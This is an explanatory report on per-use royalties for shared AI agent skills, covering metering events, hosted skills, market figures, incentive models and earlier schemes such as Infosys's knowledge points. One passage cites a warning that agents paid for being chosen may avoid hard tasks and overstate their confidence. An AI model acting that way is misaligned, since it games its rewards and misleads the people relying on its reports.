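# Paying the creators of shared AI skills for each use, and how such payments are gamed

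## Agent skills, and what counts as a paid use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by reading files, running commands and calling other software. Much of this work is the same from one user to the next, such as filling in a form, releasing a new version of a program, or checking a contract against a company's rules. A skill is a procedure for one such job that any number of agents can load or call. Creators share skills, mostly for free, through skill libraries, also known as registries or marketplaces. Some projects now want to pay creators a royalty based on how often others use their skills.

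Few of these projects have handled real money, so most evidence on how royalties work in practice comes from payments between agents in general and from older pay-per-use programmes such as music streaming. Skill libraries do provide direct evidence on how a skill works, who can count its use, and how much paid use there has been so far.

### What a skill is

Most skills are folders. The open standard Agent Skills, first developed by the AI company Anthropic, defines a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. In *@Skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) fetched 56,245 skill texts and found a median length of 921 words, about two printed pages.

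A skill can also be a piece of code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that worked and reused them in later tasks, and many research systems have since kept similar libraries of functions. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers and found "skill" used for six different things, including lessons in plain language, records of past attempts and small add-ons to a model's trained weights.

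Other skills run as hosted services. The procedure stays on a server that the creator or a platform controls, and the agent sends a request and gets a result. The skills.md vendor page *Skills for agents* advertises more than 200 skills that run remotely, with premium runs charged to a prepaid dollar balance.

These forms overlap. A folder may contain little more than instructions for the agent to operate somebody's online service. In a random sample of 100 published skills, Yin and colleagues found that 42% (±10 percentage points) required an account with an external service. The company behind such a service can already count uses because every request reaches its servers, but someone who writes a plain text skill has no such way to count them.

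### One skill from discovery to completion

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses the example of a skill for PDF documents, which lets the model Claude fill in forms. When the agent starts up, it copies only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. This step is called discovery.

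A user then asks for help with a form. Claude judges that the description fits and runs a command that reads SKILL.md, which puts the full instructions into its context, the text it has in view while it works. The instructions mention two more files, and Claude opens the one about forms but not the general reference file. The folder also includes a Python script that lists the fields in a PDF, which Claude can run without reading either the script or the PDF into its context. Claude then continues the user's task with what it has learned.

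Agent Skills' own account of the process ends at execution. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a last stage, completion, in which the skill contributes to the finished task. This stage matters a good deal for a payment scheme, because a log that stops when the script exits does not show whether the form came out right. When the skill is a folder on the user's own disk, as it ordinarily is, the creator cannot see any of these steps.

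### Seven events a scheme could count

A scheme could pay for at least seven different events between a stranger first looking at a skill and the job being done well.

| Event | Who can observe it | What it costs to fake | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing view | The library's website or search service | Next to nothing: one web request | Whether anyone took the skill |
| Download | The server that holds the files | Next to nothing: a script can repeat it | Whether any agent ever had the skill available |
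| Install | The caller's machine, and the library if the install tool reports back | Little: a throwaway machine or account | Whether the skill ever fires, and how often |
| Loading into context | The software that runs the agent, or a host that serves the text each time | A few cents of model time for a typical skill; nothing if the counter trusts the client's report | Whether the agent followed the instructions |
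| Execution | Whoever runs the computer it happens on | The computing cost of the run; nothing if the payee keeps the count | Whether the output was any good |
| Settled payment | Payer, payee and the payment system | Only the fees lost on the way, if payer and payee are the same party | Whether the payer was independent and got any value |
| Accepted result | The caller, or a platform that handles the final transaction | A real transaction, or a dishonest sign-off | Whether the job would have succeeded without the skill |

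The caller here is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf a skill runs. Events in the lower rows give more information about value and are generally harder to fake. Libraries tend to publish the easily faked, public events in the top rows.

Installs are the usual measure of a skill's use. Yin and colleagues describe skills.sh, the dominant registry, as ranking skills by install count. Its leaderboard relies on anonymous reports from the install tool, according to 虎嗅网's *别急着卖Skill* (roughly, "Don't rush to sell skills", 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Because the reports are anonymous, the registry can't easily distinguish ten users from one user who installs a skill ten times, and faked download counts are an old problem. Even honest installs reflect a catchy name, a famous publisher or a mention in a popular tutorial, according to the same analysis.

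An installed skill may also never be used. Yin and colleagues argue, based on research on crowded prompts rather than direct measurement, that an agent can reliably match requests against fewer than a hundred skill descriptions held in its context. Beyond that number, an installed skill may never run, and the user isn't told that the agent missed it. Some skill creators respond by padding their descriptions with trigger phrases. Counting installs can also understate use, since a single install may serve ten thousand runs.

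Loading a skill is closer to using it. Yin and colleagues put the typical skill at 1,200 to 3,700 tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers bill for. At $15 per million tokens, a genuine load therefore costs between two and six cents. A forger would have to pay this for each genuine load, though a cheaper model would lower the cost.

A single execution is hard to define, even though executions seem the natural thing to count. SkillMarket, a project that advertises a royalty every time a skill runs, triggers the payment after each chat message. A user who asks three follow-up questions therefore pays four times for what most people would consider one job. Machines also run skills without a user's request. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a shared store of skills for calling websites directly, in which every participating machine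 re-tests its safe read-only calls every six hours. This is sensible maintenance, but under a per-run royalty it would produce four paid uses a day from a skill that its owner had forgotten, unless the meter excluded these tests.

Runs of the same skill also differ. *腾讯、阿里、字节，混战Skill商店*, a June 2026 TMTPost (钛媒体) report on the skill stores of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, quotes developers who get uncontrollable differences in output when they move a skill to another model or product. One engineer gave two summarising skills the same document and instruction and found a large gap in the tokens they used, with no warning from the store. The caller pays for those tokens on top of any royalty.

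A settled payment is the completed payment for one call. It shows that money moved, but not necessarily that the skill worked, because some designs collect payment before the skill starts.

Paying for accepted results requires someone to decide whether each result is acceptable. The 虎嗅网 analysis sets out a chain of discovery, trust, authorisation, acceptance and settlement. It argues that a skill cannot judge its own success, and that buyer and seller must agree beforehand on how to calculate the result. This can work at scale where a platform handles the final sale. ByteDance's assistant Doubao reportedly began in August 2026 to take about 12% on hotel orders that start in a conversation with it, against 8% for the same room booked through the linked platform's ordinary feed. A second Huxiu piece, 虎嗅网's *大厂AI，解锁新“收银台”* (2026), gives both rates and also reports merchants' complaint that if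 the order merely moved from one channel to the other, they pay more for a customer they already had. A completed sale is hard to fake cheaply, but it does not show whether the customer would have bought anyway.

### Copied files and hosted runs

Once a text skill is on a caller's disk, the agent reads it like any other file and sends no request to the library, so neither the library nor the creator learns how often it is used. The agent's software could report each load, but Yin and colleagues count 75 coding agents that the community install tool supports, with 54 different folders for the same file format, and a royalty would depend on all of those vendors reporting honestly. It would also depend on the callers, who can switch reporting off, rename the file, or paste its contents into the general instruction file that most coding projects already have. A licence may forbid all this, but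 the creator has no practical way to check.

Copying also undercuts the price of skills. The 虎嗅网 analysis expects a generic skill to reappear under another name soon after it sells, and 钛媒体 found people packaging free open-source skills for resale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. Sellers of skill files have adjusted their pricing. AgentKit Works' *How much should AI agent skills cost?* offers a pack of 43 skills for a one-time payment of $59 and advises against subscriptions because a downloaded skill keeps working after the customer stops paying.

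If an agent runs in a data centre, the operator can still see which skills it loads and meter their use. *OpenAI Skills API* (Willison, 2026) describes uploading a skill for analysing spreadsheet data to OpenAI and having a model run it in a command line that OpenAI hosts, so the company could record each load and each script run. But the operator has no dependable way to link the uploaded copy to its author. A digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies, so changing one word breaks the match.

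Hosting restores the meter by never handing the file over. Skill Asset Protocol, a demonstration project, shows the sequence in its own documentation:

1. The caller sends a request to the server that holds the skill.
2. The server answers with the web's standard code for "payment required" and states its terms, in the demonstration 0.25 units of a dollar-linked digital currency.
3. The caller signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request.
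4. The server checks the signature, settles the payment and issues itself a permission valid for one run.
5. It runs the skill, records an invocation (one call) and returns the output with a receipt.

The caller gets the result and never sees the instructions. All payments in the demonstration use test money with no value.

Hosting has drawbacks. The caller has to send its data to a stranger's server, and the host has to pay for the model and the machine. The party that earns from each use now also counts the uses, and the project describes its server as the single component that everyone must trust. Hosting also protects the skill's text only if the text stays on the server. According to the skills.md page, the chosen skill's instructions enter context before the remote work begins. If that context belongs to the caller's agent, the caller can keep the instructions. Even if the text is well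 guarded, someone who studies enough of the skill's outputs could imitate it.

### Paying at install, counting references, charging per run

Three published designs each take a different event from the table as the thing to count.

Unbrowse charges agents when they install a skill. Websites fetch their own data through internal addresses that visitors never see. When an agent browses a site through Unbrowse, the software records these addresses and publishes them as a skill, so that later agents can get the data without a browser. An agent pays once to install the skill, from $0.005 to about $0.02, and then runs it locally without paying the marketplace again. Searching the marketplace costs a separate $0.001 to $0.005 per query.

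Tham and colleagues derive a price ceiling from the agent's alternative, which is to work the site out for itself. A rational agent pays only if

f_route < c_rediscovery,

where f_route is the total fee and

c_rediscovery = c_latency + c_compute + c_tokens + p_fail × c_retry.

The terms on the right are the cost of waiting for pages to load, of running a browser, of the model's reasoning about the page, and of a retry multiplied by the chance of needing one. Their estimate for the whole is $0.10 to $0.53 per task. It assumes the token prices of Claude Opus 4, so the ceiling comes down as models get cheaper. For sites that charge for access they give a fuller condition,

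f_search + f_install + n × f_exec < c_rediscovery,

with n the number of paid executions. This sets n executions against a single rediscovery, which suits an agent that would save what it found. An agent that would otherwise open a browser every time could afford to pay more.

About 70% of each install fee goes to the people or agents who contributed to the skill, in proportion to how much their edits changed it. Tham and colleagues concede that a contributor might inflate this measure with many small, redundant edits, and they ignore edits below a minimum size. At the lowest price, all contributors together receive $0.0035 per install, or $3,500 for a million installs. Someone who runs the skill every minute for a year pays the same install fee as someone who tries it once. Unbrowse also has an optional fee of $0.001 to $0.01 per call, but it goes to the owner of the website. The owner's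 server receives each call and can refuse to answer it, whereas the skill's author doesn't receive the calls and can't block them.

The @skills protocol of Yin and colleagues counts references to a skill. A user or an agent types a path, such as the names of a library, an author and a skill, and the skill's text loads without installation. Yin and colleagues compare the move from counting installs to counting references with the move from counting album sales to counting plays. They argue that an obscure skill gets an install count of zero and its author gives up, while a reference count would register even occasional use. They don't propose payment, and they leave for future work a test of whether authors publish more when references are counted.

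Each reference to a remote skill checks with the source for a newer version, so a library that hosts the skill could count those checks. That count would miss some uses. A path can point straight at GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which case the library receives no check to count. A user can also save a copy into a project, and from then on the same path opens the local copy. A skill that a team values enough to keep would therefore drop out of the count just as the team began using it daily. A path to a folder of skills loads a menu with one line for each skill, and a counter would have to treat that as browsing rather than use.

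Projects that promise a royalty on every run need the skill to stay on a server. SkillMarket says that its own system inserts the expert's SKILL.md into the conversation, and that a blockchain contract then splits the payment between creator and platform. According to Skill Asset Protocol, each call to a skill also credits the older skills it was derived from, so a call to the newest in a chain of three pays something to all three creators. These descriptions come from the projects themselves, and SkillMarket's contract and Skill Asset Protocol's payments both run on a test network.

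If one agent used one skill a thousand times, Unbrowse's contributors would share 70% of a single fee of about a cent. An @skills library could record a thousand references, or none if the user had first saved a copy, but would pay nothing either way. Skill Asset Protocol would bill $250 at its demonstration price.

### How large the field is

Counts of published skills vary with the method. Yin and colleagues crawled public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found 56,804 skills in 1,133 of them, which they treat as an upper bound because it includes mirrors and duplicates. Two collections of other people's skills supplied 21% of the files the crawl fetched. Twenty-one major service providers, including Amazon's cloud division and Google, published 958 skills. Many of these are meant to bring agents to the provider's own product, which earns money whether or not the skill does.

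Cao and colleagues searched four marketplaces in June 2026 with 110 software-engineering keywords and collected 775,790 listings. Removing duplicates left 25,139. Most duplicates were repeats within a single marketplace, probably because the same listing matched several keywords, so the larger figure doesn't show how many skills exist. Filtering for relevance left 13,564, of which 2,067 (about 15%) pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Chinese platforms report their own totals. 钛媒体 gives more than 40,000 skills for an agent community run by the delivery company Meituan, and more than 7,000 for Meituan's directory. Nobody has reconciled these catalogues, and adding up their totals would count many skills several times.

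The broadest figures on paid use come from AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money*, which tracks services that agents can call and pay for, a much wider category than skills. On 2 December 2026 it listed 209,021 services, of which 96,056 showed measured usage, with 3.15 million calls over 30 days. AgentMarketIndex multiplies calls by published price to get a total of $74,931, which it says is not settled revenue. The call counts come from the providers' own systems, and a free trial or a seller's test call could be counted at full price.

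Even so, the total is small, and a few services account for most of it. The top service, with 1.83 million calls at two cents each, makes up 49% of the total, and the top three make up 75%. At list price, the other 96,053 services with measured usage average 19 cents each for the month. A separate count of observed payments fell by 34% in a week, and one service accounted for 69.5% of the payments that remained.

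### Whether large AI companies pay by use

As of early December 2026, no large AI company appears to pay the creators of shared skills for each call. OpenAI came close in 2024, when it tested paying the builders of customised assistants in its GPT Store (techyes, *OpenAI is experimenting with sharing revenue with builders in its GPT Store*).

Almost all the Chinese skill stores that opened in the spring of 2026 are free. According to 钛媒体, only Coze, a ByteDance platform, let creators set a price and sell their skills. The other companies make money indirectly. Alibaba's store charges nothing for a skill, but every call uses computing power that Alibaba's cloud business sells. The model developer Zhipu also earns money from calls to its models. These platforms already collect money that rises with use, but they don't share it with the skills' creators.

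Salesforce, which sells business software, runs a marketplace that does pay its suppliers, but for licences rather than for each use. The company takes 15% of a partner's sales, according to *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?*, which gives the example of a licence at $50 per user per month. Ten such licences paid for by bank transfer bring the partner $425 a month, however often the agents call the software. Paying by card adds a fee of $0.30 per transaction, which is sixty times the price of the cheapest Unbrowse install. Such fees are one reason why schemes that charge for single calls use prepaid balances or digital currency.

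The most recent move came from payment services. In late November 2026 the Chinese portal NetEase carried *手把手教你把Skill挂上支付宝挣钱，好手艺不该只有免费开源*, a tutorial on earning money from a skill through Alipay, one of China's main payment apps. Its tags include both "call" and "subscription", so it is unclear whether creators can charge for each use. In such an arrangement, callers would pay creators through Alipay.

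## How a royalty changes what creators build and share

Whether a way to charge for skills brings more or better ones depends on what creators would do without it. A creator has reason to build and share a skill if

p × n + s + u > c + m,

where p is the royalty per call and n is the number of paid calls that other people's agents will make. The term s covers anything else the creator gains from sharing, such as a reputation or sales of a related product, and u is the value of the creator's own use. On the other side, c is the cost of building the skill and making it fit for strangers, and m is the cost of upkeep.

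Suppose a skill for an obscure tax form costs $500 to build and maintain and saves $20 each time an agent uses it. The creator needs it five times, and 200 strangers need it once each. The skill would save $4,100 in all, but only $100 of that would go to the creator, so the creator doesn't build it. A royalty of $3 per use would bring the creator another $600, enough to make the skill worth building, and each stranger would still save $17.

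This is the usual problem with shared goods, where one person does the work and everyone else can wait for the benefit. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that reputation, a common remedy, works less well on AI agents, because their operators can copy or replace them, or run them under new identities.

Free sharing still happens because the other terms are often large enough. Someone who wrote a skill for their own work has already incurred most of c, and uploading it takes minutes. Companies gain through s. Yin and colleagues found that 79% of 569 skills from service providers' product repositories mention the provider's own tools by name. Reputation matters too. Miller and Drexler (1988) observed in *Markets and Computation*, an early proposal for software markets, that academic programmers already gained standing roughly in proportion to how useful their software was.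 Paying a royalty to people who would have shared anyway costs money and brings no extra skills.

### What creators share without royalties

Skills are plentiful. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) report in *Agent Skills* that the registry skills.sh grew from 2,179 listings on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February. Creators added 8,857 skills on 25 January alone, just as interest surged in OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs them. Publicity seems to have been enough to prompt these additions. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another marketplace, SkillsMP, grew fourfold in six months to more than 2 million listings.

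Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other listing, and they concluded that developers often repackage common procedures instead of covering new tasks. They also compared what creators publish with what users install. The last column below is their listing counts multiplied by their average installs.

| Type of skill | Share of listings | Average installs per skill | Share of all installs |
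|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 24.0% | 114 | 18% |
| Code generation | 14.3% | 235 | 22% |
| Debugging and analysis | 13.2% | 103 | 9% |
| Audio and video | 3.6% | 266 | 6% |
| Web search | 1.4% | 1,268 | 12% |
| Local file control | 0.6% | 42 | 0.2% |

Ling and colleagues measure demand by average installs per skill and conclude that creators oversupply software engineering, which makes up 54.7% of listings. But that average falls whenever more people publish skills for the same users. Software engineering also accounts for about half of all installs, so the oversupply looks mild. The gap between supply and demand is much larger for web search. Ling and colleagues attribute this to upkeep, because a search skill needs a stable connection to outside services and someone must repair it when those services change their interfaces or limits.

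A royalty would push creators in the right direction here, since at one cent per install the average web search skill would earn $12.68 and the average infrastructure skill $1.14. But neither sum would pay for an afternoon of repairs, and a newcomer could not count on earning the average, because a few search skills attract most of the installs.

The quality of what creators share is a bigger problem than the quantity. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 distinct skill files. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files, and a breach of the official specification in 89.3%. A skill with a defect may still work. The most common defect, a description that doesn't tell the agent when to use the skill (52.3%), can matter, but the next most common, a heading that repeats the skill's name (44.3%), only wastes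 a few words.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether bad descriptions make skills harder to find by building a simple word-matching search over 20,000 skills. The search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was defective. This modest difference could be smaller for real agents, which choose skills with a language model. Roughly a tenth of all files also triggered a safety check, for example for a password left in the text or a command that skips a safeguard. That figure is an upper bound because the checks can wrongly flag skills that are about security.

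Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that many skills are saved conversations, in which a developer solves a problem with an agent and then stores the result as a skill. This would fit the decision model, because the creator has already done the work of making a skill that works once, on one machine, and gains little from making it work for strangers. Much of that extra work takes little effort. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a list of each skill's defects, it fixed 58.4% of them in a sample of 200 skills. A library could therefore require such repairs before publication, without paying any royalty.

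### The case for paying per use

Brad Cox, a pioneer of object-oriented programming, had seen similar problems in companies' internal libraries of reusable code. In *Super Distribution and Electronic Objects* (1992), he wrote that many of them had collapsed under complaints about poor testing and documentation. He blamed weak incentives to supply good components. A chip maker gets paid whenever a customer needs another chip, but anyone can copy a software component for free, so nobody could make a living from small ones.

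Cox's remedy came from the Japanese engineer Ryoichi Mori. According to History of Information's *Ryooichi Mori Invents Early Form of Digital Rights Management*, Mori devised a system in 1983 that combined a permanent cryptographic wrapper around a digital product with a record of its use. Mori called the approach superdistribution. The reasoning, as Cox gives it, is that a program can hardly keep track of how often people copy it but can easily count how often it runs. Sellers should therefore give copies away and charge for each run:

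1. The program calls a tamper-resistant chip in the user's computer, which adds one to a stored count.
2. About once a month, the computer sends its counts to a billing organisation.
3. The user pays a bill for the programs used.
4. The organisation credits each program's owner, then debits that owner for any smaller components the program used, and credits those components' owners in turn.

A Japanese industry association built a prototype chip for the Macintosh. Cox thought the main obstacles would be objections to a usage monitor in every computer and the difficulty of getting the chip into enough machines. Supporters were still looking for adopters in 1999, and Sandia Lab News (1999) described Cox as the idea's chief champion in the United States.

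Miller and Drexler had proposed a broader scheme, which they named agoric after the Greek word for a marketplace. Pieces of software would charge one another for services and pass on the cost of computing plus a royalty for their creators. Miller and Drexler argued that charging by use instead of by copy would let occasional users afford expensive software and let anyone switch to a competitor without paying a large sum up front. It would also make small components profitable, so programmers would build on each other's work instead of redoing it. To prevent copying, they suggested running the software on a few secure machines and selling access over a network, which is how hosted skills work today.

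In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum tried using prices inside a single learning program, the Hayek machine. Its modules bid for the right to act, and each winner paid the module that had acted before it. A module's income depended on what the next one paid, rather than on how many times the module ran.

Agoric systems did not catch on. Miller and Drexler had warned that for very small transactions the accounting would cost more than it was worth. One contributor to the online discussion *Why didn't Agoric Computing become popular* points out that markets in computing did develop on a coarser scale, with Amazon's cloud business selling computing time by the second. The idea of finer-grained markets has returned with shared skills. For example, *SYLVA* (2026) proposes a market of agents with 85% royalties for creators, though it has been tested only in simulation so far.

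Maintenance may be the strongest argument for royalties on skills. Someone who sells a file once earns nothing more from its existing buyers by repairing it. A creator on a royalty loses income when a skill breaks and callers leave, so they have a reason to repair it as long as the calls saved are worth more than the work. Creators already do some maintenance unpaid. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) finds that they revise skills actively but mostly to refine and complete them, while verification, recovery from failures and security lag behind. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) finds that much of the upkeep is adapting skills written for one agent, such as Claude, to others, such as Codex. A royalty would reward that work directly because it opens a skill to new callers.

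A creator's incentive to repair a skill depends on how often the skill is used. At a royalty of $0.001 per call, a repair that takes $50 worth of time pays off only if it keeps or attracts at least 50,000 calls.

### A million small savings and a hundred large ones

A flat royalty pays the same amount for every call, whatever the call is worth. Suppose the royalty is $0.001 per call, and agents use skill A a million times, saving $0.001 each time, and skill B a hundred times, saving $500 each time.

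| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Saving per call | $0.001 | $500 |
| Total saving | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Creator's royalties | $1,000 | $0.10 |

B creates 50 times as much value as A, yet its creator earns one ten-thousandth as much as A's. A's creator collects the entire saving, so A's callers gain nothing by using the skill. Erickson's editorial *If You Wanna Play, You're Gonna Have to Pay* describes Cox's view that the amount of use is the best measure of what code is worth. Use may well be a better measure than copies sold, but here it wrongly ranks A above B.

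Creators who expect a royalty for each use will look for skills that take little effort to build and are called often. They will favour tasks that come up constantly, such as converting a date or fetching a page, over a rare procedure that takes an expert weeks to write. They will favour generic skills over specialised ones, because more people can call them. They will also favour small skills, because a creator who splits a five-step procedure into five skills can collect five royalties for the same job.

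Raising the flat rate doesn't solve the problem. At $50 per call, B's creator would earn $5,000 and B's callers would still save $450 each time, but nobody would use A. Letting creators set their own prices would help, as long as callers can tell in advance that B is worth $50.

Even without a royalty, some creators already pad their skills' descriptions to win calls. In the popular skills that Yin and colleagues examined, padded descriptions take about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones. Each user who installs such a skill pays for the longer text with every message. A royalty would add a cash reward for padding.

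### Work that brings no extra calls

Creators also decide how to divide their time among the tasks involved in a single skill. Checking that a skill never deletes the wrong file may matter most to callers, but it brings few extra calls, so a per-use royalty barely rewards it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic model of this problem. One of its examples is a teacher paid by test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

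In a simple version of the model, a worker divides attention between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a reward α for each unit of measured output. The best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more attention to each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

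The numerator matters most for skills. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, as safety testing and advertising do, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward falls by the value of the attention it draws away from task 2. If one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward rises. For example, a clear account of when to use a skill is good documentation and also brings calls.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward for measured output can be zero. Suppose that a worker cares only about the total amount of attention the job takes, not how it is divided between tasks, and that the job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured part. Any reward for measured output would then draw all the worker's attention to the measured part, so the employer does better to pay a fixed wage. This result depends on the worker being willing to do some work without a reward for output.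 People who already share skills for free fit that assumption, but a professional who publishes only for money would supply no skills without a royalty or some other payment.

A royalty would help with some of the defects that Zhang and colleagues found, but not others. A creator paid by the call has a reason to fix a description that keeps agents from finding the skill, but a password left in the file doesn't reduce calls until somebody notices it. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns of similar behavior in agents that earn credit for being chosen, which may avoid difficult tasks and exaggerate their confidence.

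Ownership can reduce the problem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strong rewards for output can work well when workers own the asset they might otherwise neglect. Their example is fast food, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Unlike someone who uploads a skill from a throwaway account, a creator who runs a hosted skill under a known name and expects years of income from it is in a similar position to the franchise owner.

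The model also implies that hard-to-measure work is better done by people other than those paid for measurable work. For example, a library could pay creators for each call and pay reviewers a fixed fee to check the skills for safety.

### Fees that turn callers away

When a skill runs on the caller's own machine, one more use costs its creator nothing, so any fee prevents some calls that would have been worth making. Miller and Drexler accepted that charging per use would lead heavy users to drop their least valuable uses, and expected the gain from new occasional users to outweigh this loss. But they were comparing pay-per-use with expensive software sold by the copy. Most skills are free today, so a fee would deter occasional users as well. A royalty would be worthwhile only if the extra or better skills it paid for made up for the calls it prevented.

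Fees add up when a task needs several skills. Miller and Drexler described a similar problem with per-copy pricing, where a program built from five components must cost at least as much as all five combined, even for a buyer who wants only one. Charging per use reduces the problem, since callers pay only for the parts that run, but a task can still run many parts. Yin and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a message that refers to five skills. At Skill Asset Protocol's demonstration price of 25 cents per call, calling each of the five once would cost $1.25.

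Independent creators also tend to set their fees too high. Suppose each task needs ten skills that have no substitutes, and the value of a task to its caller is spread evenly between $0 and $1. A single owner of all ten skills would earn the most by charging 50 cents for the set, and half the tasks would go ahead. If k separate owners each set the fee that earns them the most, their fees total k/(k + 1) dollars. With ten owners, the total is about 91 cents, and only 9% of tasks go ahead.

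The ten owners together also collect only a third of what the single owner would. Each owner keeps all of any increase in their own fee, but the other nine bear most of the loss when callers give up. The many near-duplicate skills in today's libraries limit this effect, because callers can turn to a cheaper copy. A library could also avoid it by charging one fee per task and dividing it among the creators.

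### From open files to hosted services

A royalty gives creators a reason to stop sharing their files, because they can't track how often a file is used on someone else's computer. Miller and Drexler recommended that creators sell services based on their knowledge and keep the knowledge itself private for a time. They expected the knowledge to spread eventually, and competition to bring the price down towards the cost of computing. *SkillCODER* (2026) likewise treats the text of a skill as a commercial asset that needs protection from copying.

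*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* reports that people today mostly reuse a skill by copying its file and editing the copy, and that registries don't track the link between the copy and the original. Copying lets users adapt a skill to their own tools and correct mistakes its creator never noticed. With a hosted skill, they can only send it requests and ask its creator for changes.

Independent creators who depend on royalties would probably have the most reason to close their files. A company that publishes skills to promote its own product can leave its files open because it doesn't depend on royalties.

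## What earlier pay-per-use programmes produced

The closest evidence on how creators respond to royalties comes from companies that rewarded employees for reusable code and documents, and from two Amazon programmes, one for e-books and one for voice apps. It is a rough test of the predictions that royalties lead creators to do more work, shift that work towards whatever is metered, and do little to improve quality that callers can't see.

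Rewards generally brought more contributions, and changing the payment rule quickly affected which contributions earned money. There is much less evidence that rewards improved the quality of contributions. The clearest recorded improvement came after a company made its cash rewards harder to get.

### Bonuses for reusable code

In the 1980s and 1990s, many large companies kept internal libraries of software components so that their programmers would not write the same routine twice. GTE Data Services came closest to a royalty. It paid a component's author $25 each time someone reused the component, according to *Software Reuse*, a research review by Kim and Stohr (1998). They don't report how the bonus affected GTE's library, but they cite a survey of firms in which few had formal reward programmes and those that did saw limited benefits.

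GTE's bonus was small compared with the extra work of making a component reusable. Game Developer, a trade publication, puts the cost of a reusable component at three to five times that of an ordinary one, because its author can't make simplifying assumptions about where it will run. If the ordinary version costs $1,000, the reusable one costs an extra $2,000 to $4,000, or 80 to 160 times the bonus. The employee doesn't pay this, but has to find time for the extra work before the project's deadline.

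Hewlett-Packard paid people who supplied components to its library but offered nothing to those who reused them. According to *Industry versus DoD* (Therriault and Van Nederveen, 1994), a master's thesis comparing companies with the US Department of Defense (DoD), the library grew but reuse did not. Programmers were willing to hand in components but not to search for other people's, and many of the components did not work together.

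At first, IBM's laboratory in Böblingen, Germany, gave awards only after someone had reused a component. In one year, staff proposed three cases and IBM granted one award. Therriault and Van Nederveen explain that waiting for reuse made the reward late and uncertain, which weakened the incentive to contribute. A royalty has the same drawback, since a creator does all the work before anyone uses the skill.

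IBM wrote reuse targets into employees' performance plans. It also gave employees points, exchangeable for money, for using existing components or supplying new ones. Requests for components rose at once, but IBM introduced the payments alongside the targets and pressure from managers, so their separate effect can't be determined. Some employees raised their scores by including very large components when their programs needed only a fraction of the functions.

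*Management Issues and Software Reuse* reports similar results from a controlled experiment. Programmers who reused code under moderate or strong encouragement were more productive than those who reused none, but strong encouragement tended to produce improper reuse. Reusing a module was generally a waste of effort if the new system needed 30% of it or less. The experiment is better evidence of cause than any company's history, although it tested encouragement from managers rather than money.

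None of these schemes provides evidence that pay improved quality, though Therriault and Van Nederveen argue that the lack of pay hurt it. DoD libraries graded components from level one, with no formal testing or documentation, to level four, with both complete. Contributors received nothing extra for higher grades, so they had no reason to go beyond level two, and adapting a level-two component could cost more than writing a new one. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements, but it is consistent with the state of today's free skills. It is also a stronger reason to pay for higher grades than to pay for each use.

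### Points for sharing at Infosys

Infosys, an Indian software services company, ran the best-documented scheme. In 2000 it launched a central website, KShop, where employees could share project proposals, case studies and code. Few used it. In the first quarter of 2001 the company began awarding employees "knowledge currency units" for contributing material and for reviewing other people's. Contributors earned units whether or not anyone used their material. Employees could exchange the units for money or prizes, and a public scoreboard showed who had earned the most.

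In the first year, Infosys employees added more than 2,400 items, and nearly 20% of staff contributed at least one. The company distributed over 130,000 units that year, or about 54 per item, shared between contributors and reviewers. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles in the Management of Knowledge* (Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2005) reports on a three-year study of the company, based on 56 interviews and a researcher's 45-day stay.

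The volunteer reviewers could not keep up, and items of doubtful quality went onto the site. Colleagues gave high ratings to some of these, and a manager told the researchers that people were gaming the system. Searching became slower. One member of the team running the site described an employee who finds three documents, spends two or three days reading them and learns that none is useful. That is a serious loss of time on a six-week project, and some staff said it was quicker to ask a colleague or do the work themselves.

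Payment also threatened Infosys's informal culture of free help, in which a question sent by email could bring several answers within minutes. Employees who had given such help began to ask why they shouldn't collect units as others did. Meanwhile, some project teams kept useful material in their own local collections, and it never reached the shared site.

Infosys changed the rules in April 2002:

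- It based scores partly on how useful the people who had actually used an item found it.
- It required tangible proof for high ratings.
- It cut the units for reviewing.
- It made units harder to exchange for money and put more weight on recognition.

Over the next two quarters, the number of new contributors per quarter fell by nearly 37% and the number of new items by about 26%. Contributions later stabilised, then grew again at a slower rate. Users reported that searches took less effort and that the material was much better.

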